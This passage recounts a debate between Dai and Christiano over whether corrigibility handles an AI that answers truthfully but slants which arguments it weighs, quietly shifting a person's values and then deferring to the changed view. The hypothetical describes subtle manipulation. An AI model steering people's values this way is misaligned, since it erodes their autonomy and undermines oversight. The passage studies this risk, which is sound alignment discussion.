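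Dai had pressed Christiano on the same point in the discussion of Armstrong's billionaire. Suppose an AI honestly says it wants to discuss whether someone should change their values, and answers every question truthfully, but gives too much weight to certain kinds of argument. The person may notice nothing wrong and adopt a mistaken view, and the AI will then defer to that view. Christiano agreed that an AI in his proposal would accept correction from the person as they are now, even if the AI had helped to change them. He wanted it to influence people's values only in ways they would want, and he thought changes such as compulsory schooling and weaker family ties might already have altered values more than AI would.

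Dai answered that many people have only a vague idea of how they want their values to change, so the AI's own habits would largely determine how those values changed. Christiano accepted that this was a separate problem that corrigibility wouldn't solve, but considered it less urgent.
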